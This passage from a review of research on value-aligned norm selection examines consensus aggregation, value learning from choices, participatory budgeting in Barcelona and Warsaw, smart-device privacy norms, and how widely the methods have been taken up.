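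These settings can determine whether a norm permits or prohibits an action. When Serramià's formula is applied to the European results, permitting adoption by same-sex couples scores 0.11 if $p=1$ and countries are weighted by population. It scores −0.17 if $p=1$ and all countries count equally, and −0.12 if $p=\infty$. The solver would therefore permit adoption in the first case and prohibit it in the other two.

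The word "egalitarian" is misleading, because the egalitarian setting protects the country whose opinion is furthest from the consensus, whether that country favors adoption or opposes it. Moving from $p=1$ to $p=\infty$ turns the permission into a ban when countries are weighted by population, but slightly weakens the case for a ban when they are weighted equally. The couples whom the norm would affect get no extra protection, because the formula measures the distance between opinions, not who bears the consequences. The egalitarian setting would help the wheelchair users in the ramp example only if their value systems, and not just their needs, were unusual.

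The egalitarian consensus is also easier to manipulate, and Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can change it significantly. If the tenth person in the example above claims a weight of 0 instead of 0.2, the consensus at $p=\infty$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, closer to what that person really wants. At $p=2$ it falls only to 0.72, and at $p=1$ it stays at 0.8.

Someone therefore has to choose $p$ and the influence of each participant. Abia Alonso and colleagues recommend $p=1$ when value systems are similar and $p=\infty$ when they are polarised. They say intermediate settings carry no risk of ignoring either side, but admit that the right one is hard to find. The claim of "no risk" is too strong, because Lera-Leri and colleagues also report a setting equally far from the two extremes, where permitting adoption scores −0.04 when countries are weighted by population.

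### When people mean different things by a value

Two people can both rank security first, yet one may support gun control while the other wants a gun for self-defence. Abia Alonso and colleagues argue that averaging such judgements may produce an interpretation that nobody holds. If one person scores gun ownership at 1 for security and the other at −1, the mean is 0, which implies that guns have nothing to do with security.

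They consider averaging suitable when interpretations differ slightly. When interpretations are opposed, one option is to split the value, so that people choose between "personal security" and "public security". This shows the disagreement as a difference in ranking but doesn't resolve it. People could also deliberate until they share a definition. A citizens' panel needs no data on individual value systems, but its outcome may depend on group dynamics such as groupthink.

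They also propose judging a consensus by the decisions it leads to. Under their principle of minimal decision divergence, these should be as close as possible to the decisions each person's own value system would produce. This is a sensible target for Serramià's purposes, since value systems can select the same norms even when their numbers differ widely, and a small numerical difference can change which norms are selected. When they wrote in 2025, no algorithm existed for finding such a consensus.

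### Several agreements instead of one

If a society contains distinct groups, a single consensus may represent none of them. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) therefore use an algorithm that lets people form several. Each person starts with a value system and a limit on how much difference they will tolerate. The algorithm links people who are within each other's limits. In each round, everyone moves a little towards the people they are linked to, while their original position pulls them back, most strongly on the values they care about most. Links form and break as people move, and each group that remains connected settles on a shared value system.

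Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues tested this on estimated value systems for 876 participants in the Dutch energy survey. The tightest limits gave 45 groups, one large and many with a single person. As the limits loosened, the number of groups fell to 8, then 3, and finally 1. A single consensus would have hidden disagreements such as the one among the 8 groups, where one group ranked the policy of becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole country first and another ranked it last.

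Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues derived these limits from the distances between people's value systems, using the quartiles and the maximum, rather than having participants set them. The number of groups therefore depends more on the researchers' choice of cut-off than on anyone's willingness to compromise. The algorithm also compares people's current positions with each other, not with where they started. If five people stand at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale, each with a limit of 1.5, neighbours are close enough to link. All five can then end up at 2, which moves the people at 0 and 4 further than their limits allow.

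The agreements this method produces fit people's value systems better than a single consensus does, as expected when there are more agreements to choose from. The method is harder to use when a norm has to apply to everyone. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a municipality could set different energy policies in different areas, but neighbours with opposed views on child adoption still live under the same law.

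They also applied the method to the European data. At the middle cut-off, the countries split into a mainly Western group that leans towards permissiveness and a mainly Eastern group, including Italy and Portugal, that leans towards religion. In their shared judgements, one group approves of both adoption and divorce, while the other disapproves of adoption under both values. The paper attributes the approving judgements to the religious group, but its labels appear to be swapped, since the 2022 figures for individual countries show approval mostly in the West. If the labels are corrected, Serramià's method would permit adoption in the Western group and prohibit it in the Eastern one, whatever weights either group gave the two values.

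### Learning value systems from choices

The aggregation methods need everyone to score every action against every value, which is a lot of work. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) instead learn these scores from comparisons, using the same kind of choice model that developers use to fit reward models in RLHF. Their algorithm learns one shared meaning for each value and sorts people into groups that weigh the values differently.

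They tested it on 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. The values were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. A single value system matched about 81% of the travellers' choices. Using three value systems, one for each group of travellers, raised this to 84.5%. About 262 people were in the group that cared mostly about comfort, 88 in the time group and 38 in the cost group. Business travellers were more than twice as common in the time group as in the whole sample, and shoppers were nearly twice as common in the cost group. The algorithm had no data on the purpose of anyone's trip, which suggests that the groups reflect real differences.

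An ordinary reward model that ignored the three values matched about 96% of the choices, but its scores no longer corresponded to time, cost or comfort. The readable value system was about 12 percentage points less accurate in this experiment. That loss of accuracy probably isn't justified for predicting ticket sales, but a policymaker who has to defend a norm in public needs to be able to say which values it serves.

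This approach brings Serramià's method closer to learning from human feedback, because the weights come from people's choices and a solver could still use them. The researchers still had to name the three values and specify what counted as better for each. For example, they treated a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. When a route was better on only one of these, the algorithm could determine which route counted as more comfortable, and Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this is why the single value system put nearly all its weight on comfort.

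Choices also reflect people's circumstances. Travellers in the cost group had incomes about 9% below average and were less likely to have a car available. Their preference for cheap trains may show what they can afford rather than how highly they rank saving money.

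## Who has used the work, and for what

Serramià's method has come closest to real public decisions in participatory budgeting, where residents propose projects and vote on which ones the city should fund. Choosing projects resembles choosing norms, since some proposals exclude each other and others are redundant, but the projects must also fit a budget. In *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) extended the method to this problem and tested it on past votes in Barcelona and Warsaw.

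### Participatory budgets

Low turnout is one of the main reasons Serramià and colleagues consider values as well as votes in participatory budgeting. Normally only 1% to 15% of the voting population takes part. They argue that counting the elected government's values gives non-voters some indirect influence, because the government represents them too. They also hope that governments will put more money into participatory budgets, which usually cover 1% to 10% of spending, if the results fit the governments' own aims.

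They inferred each government's value system from its accounts, assuming that a city spends most on what it values most. Each value's relevance is its share of the spending. Barcelona spent €403 million on social welfare and €28 million on sport, which gives relevances of 0.195 and 0.014. A proposal promotes a value by 1 if it belongs to the matching spending category and by 0 if it doesn't. Renewing the plants and children's area in one district promotes both ecology (0.119) and equality (0.190), so its alignment score is the sum, 0.309.

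The program then looks for affordable selections of projects whose total votes can't be increased without reducing alignment, or vice versa. There are usually several, and Serramià and colleagues choose among them with rules from bargaining theory, treating residents and government as two parties who must agree. The Nash rule picks the selection with the highest product of total votes and total alignment.

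In the Sants district, which had €3.6 million to spend, the selection with the most votes included a "superblock" with 2,004 votes. The Nash rule replaced it with a street pedestrianisation that had 1,626 votes, because the city spends more on social welfare than on ecology. The resulting selection had 1.8% fewer votes and about 4.5% more alignment. A second rule, adapted from one by Kalai and Smorodinsky, is designed to bring votes and alignment to similar shares of their maximums. In Sants it dropped the most popular proposal, a park improvement with 3,351 votes, and kept only 90.1% of the possible votes.

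The table gives results for the Nash rule as percentages of the highest total possible.

| Budget | Votes kept | Alignment if only votes count | Alignment under the Nash rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Les Corts, Barcelona | 96.8% | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| Sants, Barcelona | 98.2% | 86.6% | 90.5% |
| Warsaw, city-wide | at least 95.1% | 81.8% | at least 95.1% |

On average across Barcelona's ten districts, the Nash rule kept 98.3% of the votes that the vote-maximising selection would have received, and reached 96.6% of the highest possible alignment. For Warsaw's 19 budgets, the averages were 97.3% and 96.5%.

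Barcelona funds proposals in order of popularity, skipping any that no longer fit the budget, which doesn't maximise votes. In Sants this produced five projects with only 60.4% of the possible votes and 24% of the possible alignment, a comparison that appears only in a footnote. Maximising votes without considering values would have raised alignment to 86.6%, and the Nash rule would have added about four points more. Nearly all the improvement over the real outcome therefore comes from fitting more projects into the budget.

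This may not be an improvement, because adding up votes favours many cheap projects over a few expensive ones. Of the selections the paper reports for Sants, only the real one includes the district's second most popular proposal, a €1.6 million sports renovation with 2,890 votes. The alignment score has the same bias. A €200,000 pedestrianisation and a €1.3 million redevelopment of a square both score 0.195, because each counts as one social welfare project.

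Spending is also a doubtful measure of values. Healthcare has the lowest relevance in Barcelona, at 0.012, but a city may spend little on healthcare because another level of government pays for it. The measure also favours projects in areas the city already funds well, even though residents may have proposed a project because the city neglects that area. The argument from low turnout would be stronger if the values came from the programme on which the government was elected. Serramià and colleagues plan to explore other ways of eliciting values.

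### Norms for smart devices

At King's College London, Serramià worked with Natalia Criado and Michael Luck on norms for devices such as smart speakers. This work still uses norms, but it takes them directly from what users say they would accept instead of ranking values.

People often click through privacy questions without thinking, so asking them more questions may not reveal what they want. In *Predicting Privacy Preferences for Smart Devices as Norms*, Serramia, Seymour and colleagues (2023) instead predict a person's answer by averaging the answers of people who responded similarly to other questions. A clearly favourable prediction becomes a permission to share the data, and a clearly unfavourable one a prohibition. If the prediction is near neutral, the device gets no norm and has to ask the person.

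They tested this on a survey of 1,737 people with 825 possible questions. On a five-point scale, the predictions were off by 0.60 points on average, compared with 1.04 for predicting everyone's average answer and 1.61 for guessing at random. They then asked 47 people to rate norms predicted for them alongside randomly generated ones. People rated the predicted norms as more appropriate, but the improvement closed only 24% of the gap between the random norms and a perfect rating. Random norms are also an easy standard to beat, and they didn't ask these participants to rate norms based on the average answer.

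*Multi-user Norm Consensus* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2024) addresses devices in shared rooms, which have to satisfy several people. In its example, three colleagues are in a meeting room with a smart assistant. Anna accepts file sharing except for voice recordings, Ben accepts file sharing, and Claire accepts it if the device notifies her. The resulting norm permits the assistant to share files other than voice recordings if it notifies the colleagues. The main result is a proof that the method finds the smallest set of norms covering every case on which all the users agree.

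On 4,200 generated problems with five users each, finding an agreement took about 0.04 seconds on average. However, the method helps little when people disagree, because it sets no norm for those cases. If one care home resident wants music in the common room and another wants silence, the care robot still has to decide what to do.

### Judging norms by their outcomes

The main rival to Serramià's formalisation comes from his own institute, IIIA-CSIC. In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) define a value as a preference between states of the world. Someone who values equality between men and women, for example, prefers a world where both earn the same. Norms affect which states follow from people's actions, so Sierra and colleagues ask whether a norm leads to better states. Serramià instead asks whether the action it regulates is praiseworthy.

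They describe the world as a set of states linked by actions, and a path as a sequence of steps from state to state. If $P_n$ is the set of paths possible under norm $n$, and $\text{Prf}_v(s,s')$ says from −1 to 1 how much better state $s'$ is than state $s$ for value $v$, the norm's degree of alignment is

$$
\frac{\sum_{p\in P_n}\;\sum_{(s,s')\in p}\text{Prf}_v(s,s')}{\sum_{p\in P_n}\text{length}(p)}
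$$

which is the average improvement per step. There are usually too many paths to list, so they propose sampling some at random.

Sierra and colleagues criticise the norm-selection work for neither defining values nor modelling how far a norm supports a value. The criticism applies to the 2018 method, but the value judgement functions in the 2023 paper address most of it.

Looking at outcomes is better for norms with side effects. Suppose a duty to clean up litter leads people to drop more of it because they expect others to remove it. Serramià's score wouldn't change, since cleaning up is still praiseworthy. A simulation could show that the streets get dirtier, provided its designer allowed for this reaction. A simulation can also compare a 20% tax with a 30% tax, which Serramià's method would treat as two candidate norms needing separate judgements.

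Serramià's method needs no model of how people will behave, a considerable advantage when no reliable model exists. It also handles wrongs that leave no visible damage. Secretly reading a neighbour's letters is blameworthy with respect to privacy even if nothing else changes, but an outcome-based method misses this unless the designer has made the intrusion part of the state.

The formula of Sierra and colleagues measures change. Barez and Torr (2023) build on it in *Measuring Value Alignment*, using the example of a self-driving car. Always driving slowly keeps the car safe and scores 0 for safety, because nothing changes. Driving fast when the car is safe scores about −0.22. The formula ranks these two correctly, but it would also give 0 to a norm that kept the car permanently unsafe.

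In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (2023), Montes, Osman and colleagues avoid this by checking how far an outcome meets a goal, such as a low Gini index (a standard measure of inequality). They hold that "a norm is not moral in itself" and that its moral worth depends on its effects. They also want agents to work out and agree on norms themselves, using values that people have given them, whereas Serramià leaves the choice to a policymaker.

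Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani extend the outcome-based approach to several values at once in *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System*. They criticize earlier work for matching norms to a single value or a preferred subset. They cite Serramià's 2020 paper as one of three that introduced the idea of aligning norms with values, but they build on a tax simulation by Montes and Sierra and compare their results only with that. Their criticism applies more to Montes and Sierra than to Serramià, whose methods consider the whole value system.

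In the simulation, a government sets tax rates, redistribution, fines and the share of tax evaders it catches. Equality depends on the Gini index, and fairness depends on how likely an evader is to be in the poorest of five groups. Montes and Sierra optimised one value at a time. Their best norms for equality scored 0.95 on equality and 0 on fairness, and their best norms for fairness scored 0.59 on equality and 0.93 on fairness. Riad and colleagues found norms that scored 0.86 on equality and 0.80 on fairness.

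Their solution isn't directly comparable with Montes and Sierra's, though it looks like a good compromise. It catches 92% of evaders, but the scenario limits the rate to 50% because enforcement is difficult, and Montes and Sierra's solutions stay below that limit. The definition of fairness is also contestable, so someone still has to decide what a value means in the outcome-based approach.

### How far the work has travelled

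Serramià's papers are among the results of VALAWAI, a European project on AI systems that take human values into account. According to the European Innovation Council's *VALAWAI* page, the EU is contributing €3.9 million, and the project applies its research to social media, social robots and medical protocols. The project's entry in the EU research database, CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, includes the 2023 paper on encoding ethics and another 2023 article he wrote with Moretti and others. VALAWAI also helped fund the participatory budgeting study. The list of results is evidence that the project supported this research, but not that its robots or medical tools use his method.

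Serramià's collaborators have reused the work most closely, developing the aggregation methods and the 2022 reinforcement-learning paper with him. Elsewhere the work mostly appears as a reference. Tzeng and Dignum list both the 2018 and the 2023 paper, and *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024), a simulation study of multi-agent systems, lists the 2023 one. These entries show that researchers know the work but don't establish that they have used it. Barez and Torr build on Sierra and colleagues and don't cite Serramià.

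In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) cite Serramià as an example of how inconsistently researchers define value alignment. They write that his definition, which focuses on preferences between norms, "seems far removed from the others in the literature". This difference helps to explain the limited uptake of his work, since most value alignment researchers want to know how an AI system should behave, while his solver recommends rules for a society.

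Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026), who work in Serramià's field, present the fit between norms and values as an open challenge in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, partly because people join and leave a society and their values change. Serramià's solver could be run again after each change, but it cannot detect the changes.

Research on language models has mostly taken a different approach. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers from that field and found that a central group of 75 treats alignment as optimising for preferences. These papers usually model values only indirectly, through people's ratings. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) reports that few studies address value alignment in groups of agents built on language models. Norms for a whole group would be natural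 to try there, but no published study appears to have used Serramià's method for this.

No city, company or device maker appears to have adopted any of his methods either. The budgeting study reanalysed votes that Barcelona and Warsaw had already held, the privacy study used a survey in which people rated norms, and the method for shared devices has run only on generated data. In December 2024, the Spanish National Research Council registered a software library for calculating value alignment. CORDIS lists the library under VALAWAI's intellectual property, but registration doesn't show that anyone uses it. The code and data for the budgeting study are public, so a city could repeat the analysis on its own votes before deciding whether to adopt the method.
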